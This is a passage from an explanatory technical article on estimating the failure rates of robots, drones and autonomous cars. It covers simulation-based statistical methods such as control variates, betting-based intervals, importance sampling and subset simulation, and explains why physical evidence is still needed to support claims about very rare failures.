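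Correlations between averages can mislead in the same way. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *DreamFAR* (2026) both describe simulators that learn to generate what happens when a robot acts. The first reports a correlation of 0.983 between the predicted and real success rates of six robot-control programs, each tested in the same 90 sessions. The second reports 0.71 across six combinations of program and task, although its simulator tended to overstate how much of a task the robot would complete. These correlations measure how well a simulator ranks programs or tasks, but control variates depend on the correlation between simulated and real results in individual trials of one program, which could be near zero even if the averages matched perfectly.

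### Checking the results as they arrive

The drone's developer would probably check the results after each windy day and might stop flying once the interval seemed narrow enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of trials is fixed in advance. If the developer checked after each of five equal batches of trials, the chance that at least one of the five intervals missed the true rate would be about 14%.

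An *e-process* avoids this problem by treating the test as a series of bets. Suppose a gambler wants to show that the drone's failure rate in severe gusts is not 20%. The gambler starts with 1 unit of wealth, chooses a stake *λ* before each real landing, and afterwards multiplies the wealth by

1 + *λ*(outcome − 0.2)

where the outcome is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. With a stake of −0.5, each success multiplies the wealth by 1.1 and each failure by 0.6. If the true rate is 20%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the gambler can expect no gain. The same is true of any other stake. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then shows that the chance of the wealth ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20.

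If the wealth reaches 20, the developer can rule out a failure rate of 20% with 95% confidence. After 59 successes and 5 failures, for example, the wealth would be about 21.5. The developer runs the same game against every other possible rate, and the rates not ruled out form the interval. By Ville's theorem, the 95% confidence holds over the whole sequence of bets, so the developer can check after every landing and stop at any time.

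*Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators only to choose the stakes, and does not need paired simulated and physical trials. When testing the candidate failure rate of 20%, a simulated rate of 9% would favor a bet on success, and a simulated rate of 30% would favor a bet on failure. If the true rate were 8%, the bet on failure would lose money. The interval would then shrink more slowly, but it would still be valid, because only real landings change the wealth.

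The method builds on *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026), which uses a bank of simulators and gives more weight to those that have predicted the real outcomes well. The earlier method gives a single estimate without an interval. In a test of how accurately a robot arm placed a bucket, this estimate was usually better than a plain average of the real trials, but there was no benefit when the bank was strongly biased.

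In a fuller study, *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), Chen and Weng tested the e-process on artificial data, a humanoid robot following commands, a four-legged robot pushed by a pendulum, and a mobile arm. They report intervals 51.6% narrower than those of nine other methods, or about 32% narrower with at most 30 trials. They left SureSim out of the comparison, which they could apply to only one of the tasks. They had no matching simulator for the pendulum and mobile-arm tests, so they used a bank of artificial distributions instead.

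That was possible because the e-process uses only the average and variance that each simulator predicts. This makes it easy to apply, but it can't take advantage of a simulator that predicts which individual landings will fail. With a correlation of 0.95, control variates could make the drone's 200 landings as informative as 1,900, while the e-process would not use the correlation.

### Bayesian and multi-fidelity estimates

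A Bayesian analyst can use the simulator to form a starting belief about the failure rate, then update it with real trials, but has to decide how much to trust the simulator. Suppose the analyst treats the simulated rate of 9% as 9 failures in 100 real landings. Adding the 16 failures in 200 real landings gives 25 in 300, or 8.3%, with an interval of about ±3.1 points. Counting all 20,000 simulated runs as real would give 9.0%, and the 200 real landings would have almost no effect.

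This approach also works without pairs, which helps when the developer cannot recreate real landings in the simulator. But the simulator's bias no longer cancels. If the simulator had predicted 4%, the same calculation would have given 6.7%. The developer chose 100 landings by judgement and needs some evidence for that choice, such as how well the simulator predicted earlier versions of the drone.

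*Multi-fidelity* methods combine several models that differ in accuracy and in the computing or physical testing they require. The drone's developer might have a simple wind model that runs in milliseconds, a detailed simulator that takes a minute, and real landings. The detailed simulator can correct the simple model just as real landings correct the detailed simulator. Another test in *Sim2Val* used simulations with traffic that did not react to the car as control variates for simulations with reactive traffic, which need more computing. For one measure of how far the car strayed from a reference path, 350 reactive runs paired with non-reactive ones gave the same precision as 715 reactive runs alone. The test used no real car, so the result shows only a reduction in computing.

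The formula for the variance also shows how to divide a budget. The best number of extra runs per pair is approximately

√(*ρ*²/(1 − *ρ*²)) × √(cost of a physical trial/cost of a simulated run)

If a real landing costs as much as 10,000 simulated ones and the correlation is 0.68, the developer should run about 93 extra simulations for each pair. For 200 pairs that is 18,600, close to the 20,000 in the example.

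### What breaks these estimates

The most serious problem arises when the paired trials do not represent the conditions of service. Suppose the test team, for safety, does not fly in the worst fifth of severe gusts, but the extra simulated runs include them. The simulated drone fails on 39% of landings in those gusts and 9% in the rest, or 15% overall. Control variates would then raise the estimate from real flights from 8% to about 11.8%. But if the real drone would fail on 60% of landings in the worst gusts, its overall rate would be 18.4%, far outside the reported interval. The formula treats the difference between 9% and 15% as chance variation, although the team caused it by choosing when to fly.

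Landings with correlated outcomes also make the interval too narrow. If the team flies 20 landings on each of ten afternoons, and outcomes on the same afternoon have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 landings contain about as much information as 69 independent ones. Mahboob and colleagues kept their trials independent by switching their robot arm off and on again and letting it cool for at least a minute between trials. A drone team cannot control the weather, so it has to spread its landings over more days.

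Random mismatches in starting conditions do less harm than systematic ones. If the team's wind gauge stands some distance from the pad, the simulated drone will meet slightly different gusts from the real one, which lowers the correlation between their results and widens the interval. Badithela and colleagues reduced this problem by using the same random seed for the real and simulated robot. They also simulated 20 starting positions within a 2-centimetre square around each real one and averaged the results. A mismatch is systematic if, for example, the paired simulations use measured wind but the extra runs use a wind model that is too gentle. The simulator's bias then differs between the two groups and does not cancel.

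Changing the system creates a similar difficulty. If the developer updates the landing software after flying the 200 pairs, rerunning every simulation with the new release does not help, because nobody knows whether the simulator's errors are the same for both releases.

Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, offer a partial remedy. They train a model on results from older releases, other places or simulation, and use its predictions as the control variate for the current system. In one test they had 1,000 results for each of five earlier versions of a driving program and 200 for the latest. The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4%, making it as precise as an estimate from about 325 results without the method. However, the "real" results in this test came from closed-loop simulation. In another test, data from the United States reduced the variance of an estimate for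 Germany by 15% to 20%. The method still needs new trials of the current system in the conditions it will meet in service, because the other data only improve the predictions.

Finally, the outcome may be too rare to appear in the pairs. If 200 pairs in calm air contained no failure, real or simulated, the correlation would be undefined. Prediction-powered inference would estimate the simulator's average error as zero, and the usual formula would assign that estimate no uncertainty. The developer would then report the simulator's failure rate as if the physical landings had confirmed it. SureSim and the e-process avoid this mistake, but after so few landings their intervals would be many times wider than the failure rate.

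## Estimating rare failures with fewer runs

A failure too rare to appear in 200 paired landings may also be too rare to appear in thousands of simulated ones. Suppose the developer of the invented delivery drone wants to know how often it comes down more than 5 metres from its pad, where someone may be standing. In the simulator, this happens on one flight in a million. Several methods can estimate such a rate with far fewer runs than are needed when simulating ordinary flights and counting failures. They estimate the simulated drone's failure rate, not the real one's.

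### Counting failures in ordinary runs

In plain Monte Carlo simulation, the developer draws flights at random from the ordinary mix of conditions and records the share that fail. If the true probability of failure is *p* and there are *n* runs, the relative error (the standard error divided by *p*) is

√((1 − *p*)/(*np*)) ≈ 1/√(*np*)

Since *np* is the expected number of failures, an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means 100 million runs. If each run took a minute, one computer would need 190 years and 1,000 computers would need about ten weeks. The developer would have to repeat the runs for each release.

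### Drawing dangerous cases more often

*Importance sampling* means drawing dangerous cases more often than they occur and reweighting the results to remove the distortion. The developer chooses a new distribution of conditions, called the *proposal*. If *P*(*x*) is the ordinary probability of a run *x* and *Q*(*x*) is its probability under the proposal, the run gets the weight

*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)

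The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs. For example, if severe gusts affect 0.5% of real flights but half of the simulated ones, each failure in a simulated flight with severe gusts counts as 0.01 of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal gives every run that could fail in service some chance of being simulated.

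Using a poor proposal distribution can be worse than using none. The drone's missed landings can illustrate this because we already know the failure rates in calm air, gusts and severe gusts, as well as the overall rate of 73 per 100,000 flights.

| Share of runs in calm air, gusts and severe gusts | Weight of a failure in calm air | Runs needed for 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, 9.5%, 0.5% (as in service) | 1 | 137,000 |
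| 61%, 29%, 10% (the best choice) | 1.5 | 41,000 |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | 3.6 | 75,000 |
| 1%, 1%, 98% | 90 | 1.9 million |

Severe gusts cause most of the failures, but if the developer simulates almost nothing else, the few failures in calm air have a weight of 90 each, and the estimate swings depending on whether one happens to appear. Even the best choice of wind saves only about two-thirds of the runs. To save more, the developer has to choose finer details, such as a gust that arrives just before touchdown when the battery is low.

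The ideal proposal would draw only runs that fail, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal *p*, and a single run would give the exact answer. Building this proposal would require already knowing *p* and every run that fails, so a program can only try to approximate it.

### Learning a proposal

The *cross-entropy method* learns a proposal in rounds. For the drone, the developer first simulates 1,000 ordinary flights and picks the 10% that land furthest from the pad, perhaps those more than 60 centimetres away. Many of these flights will have met a late gust. A program fits a new distribution to them, using the weights to give likely flights more influence than unlikely ones. The developer draws the next 1,000 flights from that distribution, and the worst 10% may land more than 1.5 metres away. The rounds continue until enough flights land more than 5 metres away.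 The developer then stops changing the proposal and draws fresh runs from it for the final estimate.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied this to driving software that is now several generations old. They simulated about 2 kilometres of a Californian motorway with five other cars, and counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold. About 500 numbers described each run, including 404 settings of the neural network that drove the other cars. Under the learned proposal, the other cars boxed in the tested car, and those behind it drove 20% faster. The researchers report that the proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

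The method saved fewer runs than that suggests. For software that steered by lidar, the proposal reduced the variance by a factor of 2 to 16, depending on the threshold, so 100,000 runs from it gave an estimate as precise as 200,000 to 1.6 million plain runs would. But learning the proposal took another 500,000 runs, so the method saved runs only at thresholds where that factor was above 6. For software that used a camera, learning took only 20,000 runs and the estimate took 50,000. At the three rarest thresholds, that estimate was about as precise as one from 150,000 to 400,000 plain runs.

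### Reaching a rare failure in steps

*Subset simulation* splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events, each contained in the one before:

*p* = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the level before)

For the drone, the levels could be increasing landing distances from the pad. The developer sets the first distance so that one run in ten exceeds it. The flights that exceed it become starting points for the next 1,000 runs. A program changes each one slightly, such as by making a gust a little stronger or later, and keeps the change only if the flight still exceeds the first distance. The rule for accepting changes also keeps likely flights more common than unlikely ones. The developer then sets the second distance so that a tenth of these new flights exceed it.

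With six levels, each passed by a tenth of its runs, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. At 1,000 runs a level, this takes 6,000 runs. Plain simulation would have a 0.6% chance of producing any failures in that many runs. If all the runs were independent, the relative error at each level would be √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)), or 9.5%, and the relative error of the product would be √6 times that, about 23%. Plain simulation would need about 19 million runs to match that error.

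The true error is larger because the runs are related. After the first level, each level's 1,000 flights are generated from 100 survivors, and many are nearly identical. If they are as informative as 300 independent flights, the error rises to about 40%. An unusual set of survivors also affects every later level, so the errors at different levels are related. If the errors at all six levels went in the same direction, they would add up to about 96%. Setting the distances from the same runs that estimate the probabilities adds a small bias, which halves when the number of runs per level doubles.

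In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) allow for more runs. For a one-in-100,000 event, they compare about 100,000 runs of subset simulation (20,000 per level) with 10 million plain runs.

They also point out that someone has to design the score that defines the levels, which requires detailed knowledge of how the system fails. Distance from the pad is a good score for a drone that drifts in the wind, but a bad one for a drone that mistakes a sunlit skylight 8 metres away for its pad and lands there, because there may be no sequence of slightly worse landings that leads to this failure. Wang and colleagues instead learn the score from labelled examples of failures and successes, though someone first has to find the failures. On a standard test in which software misreads handwritten digits, their method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of a tuned version of ordinary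 subset simulation.

### Searches that find failures but give no rate

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely ways a system can fail. Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it in the 2010s and used it on a prototype of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration sponsored as a successor to TCAS, the system airliners carry. In a simulated encounter between aircraft, a program chooses the random events second by second, such as how each pilot manoeuvres. Its score rises if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other, and falls with every unlikely event it uses. Through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by the score, the program finds near-collisions that depend as little as possible on unlikely events.

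The search found near-collisions involving the ACAS X prototype that engineers could examine and group by cause. The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS in the same encounters to look for cases in which only the new system failed. This comparison helps in deciding whether to replace a system that already works.

But a list of likely failures does not give a failure rate. The rate is the total probability of all failing runs, and the search visits only a few of them. If the most likely near-collision has a probability of one in a billion, there could be ten or ten million others like it. In a 2016 study, Kim and Kochenderfer used the cross-entropy method to estimate a rate for aircraft (cited in Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, 2026).

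Research on driving has focused on finding failures. Song and colleagues reviewed 16 methods for generating critical scenarios for end-to-end driving software, and only one estimates a failure probability, using subset simulation. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that engineers also need to know how likely a crash is when deciding what to fix first.

### Interfering only at critical moments

The largest claimed savings in driving tests come from *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023). Most of the time, the simulated cars around the tested one drive as people do in recorded traffic. At a few critical moments, a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in, with a learned probability. Each crash then gets a weight, as in ordinary importance sampling.

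Training such a network is difficult because almost all driving is uneventful and teaches it nothing about crashes. The researchers used a method they call dense reinforcement learning, which removes the uneventful moments from the training data and joins up the critical ones. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, but one trained on all the data did not.

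The table shows how many tests the researchers say each method needs for a 90% confidence interval of ±30% around the crash rate.

| Test | Plain tests | Tests with the trained network | Claimed speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
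| Real car among virtual traffic, motorway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car among virtual traffic, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The evidence is best for the first row. About 234 million plain tests gave a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million. With the trained network, about 1 test in 300 ended in a crash. After weighting, the crash rate and the mix of crash types agreed with the plain results within the precision of the test. The counts do not seem to include the runs used for training, but the same network gave an accurate estimate for a second driving program without retraining.

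The track results are harder to check. Nobody drove a real car through 25 million plain tests, so that number presumably comes from the estimated crash rate. If the network missed some kinds of crash, the estimated rate would be too low and the number of plain tests too high, which would make the speed-up look larger than it was.

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they agree on average with the team's own simulation of natural traffic. The team mainly varied other vehicles' movements and the shape of the road, two of the six layers in a common scheme for describing scenarios. Weather is in another layer, so the crash rates leave out most of the effect that rain or fog might have.

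### Many inputs

A run's weight is a product with one factor for each random input, so small changes to many inputs can make the weights extremely uneven. Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*,

(Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*²

which equals the number of runs if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if one run outweighs all the others. Suppose every input follows a normal distribution, and the proposal shifts each average by a fifth of a standard deviation. With 10 inputs, the expected effective sample size is about 67% of the number of runs. It falls to 2% with 100 inputs, and with 500 a handful of runs will outweigh all the rest.

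O'Kelly and colleagues kept the weights stable by letting the average of each of the 404 network settings move by no more than 0.01, but this also limited how far the search could go towards unusual driving. Feng and colleagues' method reduces the instability in another way, because the weight is multiplied by exactly 1 at moments when the other cars drive naturally.

Practitioners at the car manufacturer where Song and colleagues held their workshops described the same difficulty. They said that they already use techniques similar to subset simulation, but that high-dimensional scenario spaces limit them. Even simple scenarios need many parameters, and the practitioners often could not tell which ones a published method varied. They also questioned whether the generated scenarios were realistic. The workshops included only 21 people at one company, but the calculation above suggests that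 others would face the same limit.

Language models are a more extreme case, because they choose each word or part of a word at random from tens of thousands of possibilities. The same request can therefore lead to a harmless result almost every time and a damaging one very rarely. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) modify a copy of a model so that the copy produces a chosen event more often, and use it as the proposal. If the effective sample size falls during training, they keep the copy closer to the original.

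The researchers tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could calculate separately. For one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computing used for training. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples from the smaller model, the margin covering 95% of repeated estimates was typically a factor of about 16. That is precise enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million, but not to compare two similar releases. Both models were small by current standards, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

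### A low, stable and wrong estimate

The most dangerous error in all these methods is a proposal that misses one kind of failure. Suppose gusts and sunlit skylights each cause half of the drone's far landings, or 0.5 per million flights. The developer's program has adapted its proposal to gusts, and one run in ten now ends in a far landing caused by wind. But the proposal draws sunlit skylights 1,000 times less often than they occur.

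In 10,000 runs, the developer will see about 1,000 failures, all from gusts. The estimate will be 0.5 per million, half the true rate, with a reported error of about 3%. Repeating the calculation with new random numbers will almost certainly give about the same answer. The chance of seeing at least one skylight failure is about 1 in 200,000. If one did appear, its weight of 1,000 would raise the estimate to one failure in every ten flights. The method is right on average only because a very rare, enormous overestimate balances all the underestimates.

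One version of Feng and colleagues' method underestimated the crash rate. In that version, the network trained on traffic that it was controlling. It caused more and more crashes as training went on, which looked like progress, but the resulting estimate was too low. Feng and colleagues avoided this by collecting the training data with a fixed rule for the other cars' behaviour.

O'Kelly and colleagues' results may contain a milder case. For the lidar software, they checked the estimates against 1.3 million plain runs. The importance-sampling estimate was lower at three of the four thresholds, by 19% (about 2.5 standard errors) at one of them. For the camera software, all four estimates were 33% to 56% below those from plain simulation. The thresholds share the same runs, so their results are not independent, and chance may explain part of the difference. But a proposal that missed some dangerous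 events would produce the same pattern.

More runs do little to correct this kind of error. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, tested several methods on a mathematical problem with two inputs and three separate failure regions. A version of subset simulation with a single proposal had a typical error of 84% with 50 runs per round and 73% with 200, although a fourfold increase in runs would have halved ordinary sampling error. Helal and Elvira's method, with four proposals of 50 runs each, had an error of about 16%. Another method that also used four proposals had an error of 114%, so having several proposals was not enough. Helal and Elvira's method assigns each run that reaches the current level to the proposal most likely to have produced it, which helps to keep the proposals in different regions.

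### Checks and guarantees

The effective sample size can reveal uneven weights, but a developer can calculate it only from the runs that the proposal drew. In the skylight example, the 1,000 failures have nearly equal weights, so their effective sample size would be close to 1,000. Another check is whether the weights of all runs, failed or not, average about 1, as they should. A much lower average suggests that the proposal undersamples common conditions. But if sunlit skylights appear on one flight in 10,000, leaving them out lowers the average only to 0.9999.

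Plain simulation can serve as a check at a milder threshold, where failures are common enough to count. For example, the developer could compare the two methods on landings more than 1 metre from the pad. This would show whether the proposal handles ordinary drift correctly, but it might not show whether the proposal handles skylights correctly if they cause too few of those landings to notice.

Starting the search from several different conditions also helps, as does using failures found in other ways. If adaptive stress testing or an incident report has revealed the skylight problem, the developer can calculate that failure's weight under the proposal. A weight of 1,000 would mean that the proposal needs changing. Searches for failures are therefore useful even to someone who only wants a rate, although this check works only for failures already found.

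A *defensive mixture* gives some protection against unknown failures. The developer draws a share *α* of the runs from the learned proposal and the rest from ordinary conditions, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − *α*). If half the runs are ordinary, the largest possible weight is 2, and a skylight failure could no longer raise the estimate to one in ten. The failure would still be unlikely to appear, because 5,000 ordinary runs have only a 0.25% chance of including a failure that occurs 0.5 times per million runs.

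Dietrich and colleagues use such a mixture to calculate an upper limit on the failure rate that is valid for any number of runs. With *N* independent runs, the limit is

*m* + √(2*V* ln(2/*β*)/*N*) + 7*W* ln(2/*β*)/(3(*N* − 1))

where *m* is the importance-sampling estimate, *V* is the variance of the weighted outcomes, *W* is the largest possible weight and *β* is the accepted chance that the limit is too low. In a simulated braking test, the limit approached the true failure rate of 0.85% faster than one from plain simulation. The gain was small for a simulated quadrotor with 12 variables. After a million runs, the limit was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain simulation and a true rate of about 1.37%. The learned proposal had missed some of the failures there, but the limit remained valid because the ordinary runs covered them.

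These failures happen about once in 100 runs, and the formula is much less helpful for rarer ones. With half the runs ordinary and 95% confidence, its last term alone is about 17/*N*. Showing that the drone's rate of far landings is below one in a million would therefore take at least 17 million runs, even if none of them failed. Plain simulation would need about 3 million runs without a failure. A sharper formula might narrow the difference. But a limit that assumes nothing about where failures occur has to allow for failures that the proposal rarely produces, and those are likely to appear only in the ordinary runs.

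## Why simulated evidence runs out for the rarest failures

Suppose the developer of the invented delivery drone can afford billions of runs, and finds that the simulated drone comes down more than 5 metres from its pad on one flight in a million. The real drone might do so on one flight in a million or on a hundred. The runs cannot settle which, for three reasons:

1. Extra runs reduce sampling error but leave the simulator's own errors unchanged.
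2. The real failure rate therefore differs from the simulated one by an amount that no number of runs will reveal.
3. Limiting that amount takes physical evidence, and the stricter the claim, the more evidence it takes.

If all three are right, a developer needs roughly as many physical trials to make a claim about a very rare failure as they would without a simulator.

### The model-error floor

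He, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems*, put the first two points into a formula. The real failure rate is at most

simulated rate + sampling error + system error + environment error

The system error comes from modelling the machine wrongly, for example by giving the drone's rotors unlimited thrust. The environment error comes from modelling its surroundings wrongly, for example by making severe gusts too rare. Only the sampling error depends on the number of runs.

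Suppose system and environment errors could make the real failure rate as much as 50 per million flights higher than the simulated rate. If 100 million runs give a simulated rate of 1 per million, the standard error is 0.1, and the developer can claim only that the real rate is at most about 51 per million. After 10 billion runs the standard error falls to 0.01, but the upper bound is still about 51. The developer can lower that bound much only by learning more about the real system and its environment.

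### The rule of three

The best possible result of a set of physical trials is no failures at all. As with a missing kind of scenario, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is now the true failure probability. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

*n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 10,000 flights without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000.

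The same rule applies to the gap between simulation and reality. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or occurs only in reality, so the real failure rate cannot exceed the simulated rate plus the rate of real-only failures. Suppose the developer flies 10,000 paired trials, drawn from the ordinary mix of conditions, and finds no real-only failures. Such failures could still occur on as many as 3 flights in 10,000, or 300 in a million.

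| Paired trials without a real-only failure | Limit on real-only failures, per million flights | Limit on all real failures, if the simulated rate is 1 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 15,000 | 15,001 |
| 10,000 | 300 | 301 |
| 1 million | 3 | 4 |
| 3 million | 1 | 2 |

Adding simulated runs changes nothing in the table. To claim a rate below 2 per million, the developer needs 3 million pairs, but 1.5 million real flights without a failure would support the same claim with no simulator. The simulator does help a little, because a single real failure would make the unpaired test fail, but not the paired test if the simulator also predicted that failure.

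The developer could also fly the pairs in conditions where trouble seems likely. If all 10,000 took place in severe gusts, which affect 0.5% of flights, real-only failures in severe gusts would be limited to at most 1.5 per million flights overall. This is a big improvement for severe gusts, but it provides no evidence about other conditions, such as a sunlit skylight on a calm day.

### Miles and hours

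Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the US research organisation RAND, calculated that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Automated cars will eventually be involved in deaths, so the report also estimates how far they would have to drive to measure their death rate to within 20%. They would need to cover about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths over that distance, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

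More common events take far fewer miles to test. Human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three, about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that an autonomous system's injury rate is no higher.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list asked why the 400-year estimate assumes only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. This is a fair objection, but those cars would already be in service, so the evidence would arrive after the decision it was meant to inform. The software would also have changed many times by then.

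Butler and Finelli made the same argument about aircraft software in 1993. Their paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testing 10,000 copies at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

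Developers could also try to extrapolate from the fall in failures during debugging. In one experimental program, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six rounds of repairs. If that trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for *t* hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another *t* hours without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore supports an expectation of about another thousand. The very low failure rates they considered are still reasonable targets, because even at one catastrophic failure per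 billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of suffering one in 30 years.

A million simulated copies running at ten times real speed would complete 10 billion hours in six weeks, which seems to answer the objection in both 1993 papers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini accepted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. But they argued that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are completely trustworthy. For an autonomous system, the test equipment includes a model of the outside world.

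They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

### Why simulators are weakest on rare failures

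The argument so far would hold even if a simulator were equally accurate about common and rare failures, but there are good reasons to expect it to be less accurate about rare ones.

Simulated evidence runs out partly because developers fix the failures they find in simulation. Suppose an early version of the drone has 25 far landings per million flights, and the simulator reproduces 20 of them. The simulated rate is then 20% too low. If the developer fixes the faults behind 19 of those 20, the simulated rate falls to 1 per million and the real rate to 6. The drone is much safer, but the same simulator now reproduces only a sixth of its far landings, because the repairs removed only failures that the simulator could reproduce.

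The remaining causes of failure are often ones nobody thought to model. The same people may have written a drone's software and its simulator. If they assumed a landing pad stays still, the software will not check for movement and the simulator will contain no moving pads. A customer who puts the pad on a moored boat will expose a fault that the simulator cannot produce, however many times it runs.

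Rare failures can also come from combinations of minor problems. Suppose 50 things can go slightly wrong on a flight, such as a dirty lens or a weak battery, and each independently affects one flight in 1,000. There are 1,225 possible pairs. Any particular pair occurs on only one flight in a million, too rarely for the developer to have seen it, but at least one pair occurs on about one flight in 800. Most pairs will be harmless, but the simulator has to model all 1,225 correctly to identify the harmful ones.

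Finally, there is little data for building or checking a model of a rare event. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng call this the *curse of rarity*. Nearly all the available data contains little information about rare dangerous events, which makes it hard to estimate their rate or train software to avoid them. Such events are also hard to find in recordings. Suppose a program flags 99% of the truly dangerous flights and only 1% of the safe ones. If one flight in a million is dangerous, the program will flag about 10,000 safe flights for every dangerous one.

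The curse is worse for systems in complicated surroundings such as a street, which has too many variables for engineers to calculate the probability of rare events. He and colleagues contrast these systems with offshore platforms, which are simple enough to analyse this way.

Engineers have proposed several ways round these limits. Each relies on an assumption that replaces some of the missing physical evidence.

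### Splitting a failure into steps

A developer may be able to measure the steps that lead to a failure even when the failure is too rare to measure directly. Suppose the drone lands far from its pad only if its vision software picks the wrong spot and a separate check against satellite navigation fails to reject it. If each happens once in 1,000 flights, a few thousand real flights are enough to measure each rate roughly. Multiplying the two rates gives one in a million.

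The multiplication is valid only if the two errors are independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain why independently written programs still tend to fail together: some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose 1% of landings are difficult, perhaps because they are between tall buildings at dusk, and each step fails on 10% of these and never on the rest. Each step still fails once in 1,000 flights on average. But both fail on 1% of the difficult landings, which is one flight in 10,000. The true rate is 100 times the product. In general,

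chance that both fail = (average failure rate)² + variance of the failure rate between landings

when both steps find the same landings difficult to the same degree.

Butler and Finelli calculated how much a system's failure rate can depend on whether errors in different versions of its software are independent. In their example, three versions of a program vote on an answer once a second, and each version is wrong one time in a million. If the errors are independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour is about 1 in 100 million. If nothing is known about how the errors are related, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

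The developer can avoid assuming independence by measuring how often the check fails when the vision software has already failed. But showing that the check fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of these cases takes 3,000 vision failures, and collecting that many in ordinary service takes 3 million flights.

### Injecting faults

It is quicker to cause the first step of a rare failure deliberately than to wait for it. In *fault injection*, testers create a fault, such as cutting power to a motor, and record what happens. Suppose records from thousands of motors show that a motor stops on one flight in 100,000, and 5% of simulated flights with a stopped motor end in a far landing. The developer then cuts a motor on 300 paired flights over an empty field, and none ends in a far landing in reality but not in the simulator. By the rule of three, such mismatches occur on at most 1% of flights with a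 stopped motor, so at most 6% of those flights end in a far landing. Since a motor stops on 10 flights per million, stopped motors cause at most 0.6 far landings per million flights.

If the motor records are accurate, 300 physical trials have bounded a failure rate below one in a million. The method works because manufacturers can measure how motors wear out and testers can make a motor fail at will. But the injected fault must resemble the natural one. A motor that overheats may lose thrust gradually and cause software errors that a sudden stop would not.

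However, the result covers only far landings that follow a stopped motor. Littlewood and Strigini account for the rest with *assumption coverage*. The analyst estimates the probability that the list of faults is complete for a given flight, and cautiously assumes that the system fails whenever the list is incomplete. If 10,000 flights have shown no fault outside the list, such faults could still affect 300 flights in a million, which is 500 times the figure for stopped motors. Fault injection cannot reduce this number, because nobody can inject a fault they have not thought of.

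### Extrapolating from near misses

Near misses are much more common than accidents, and analysts can use *extreme value theory* to estimate the rate of accidents from data on near misses. The theory describes the largest of many independent measurements from the same source. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of measurements grows, that shape must belong to one family, the generalised extreme value distributions. Analysts can fit a member of this family to the worst cases they have seen and use it to estimate the chance of something worse.

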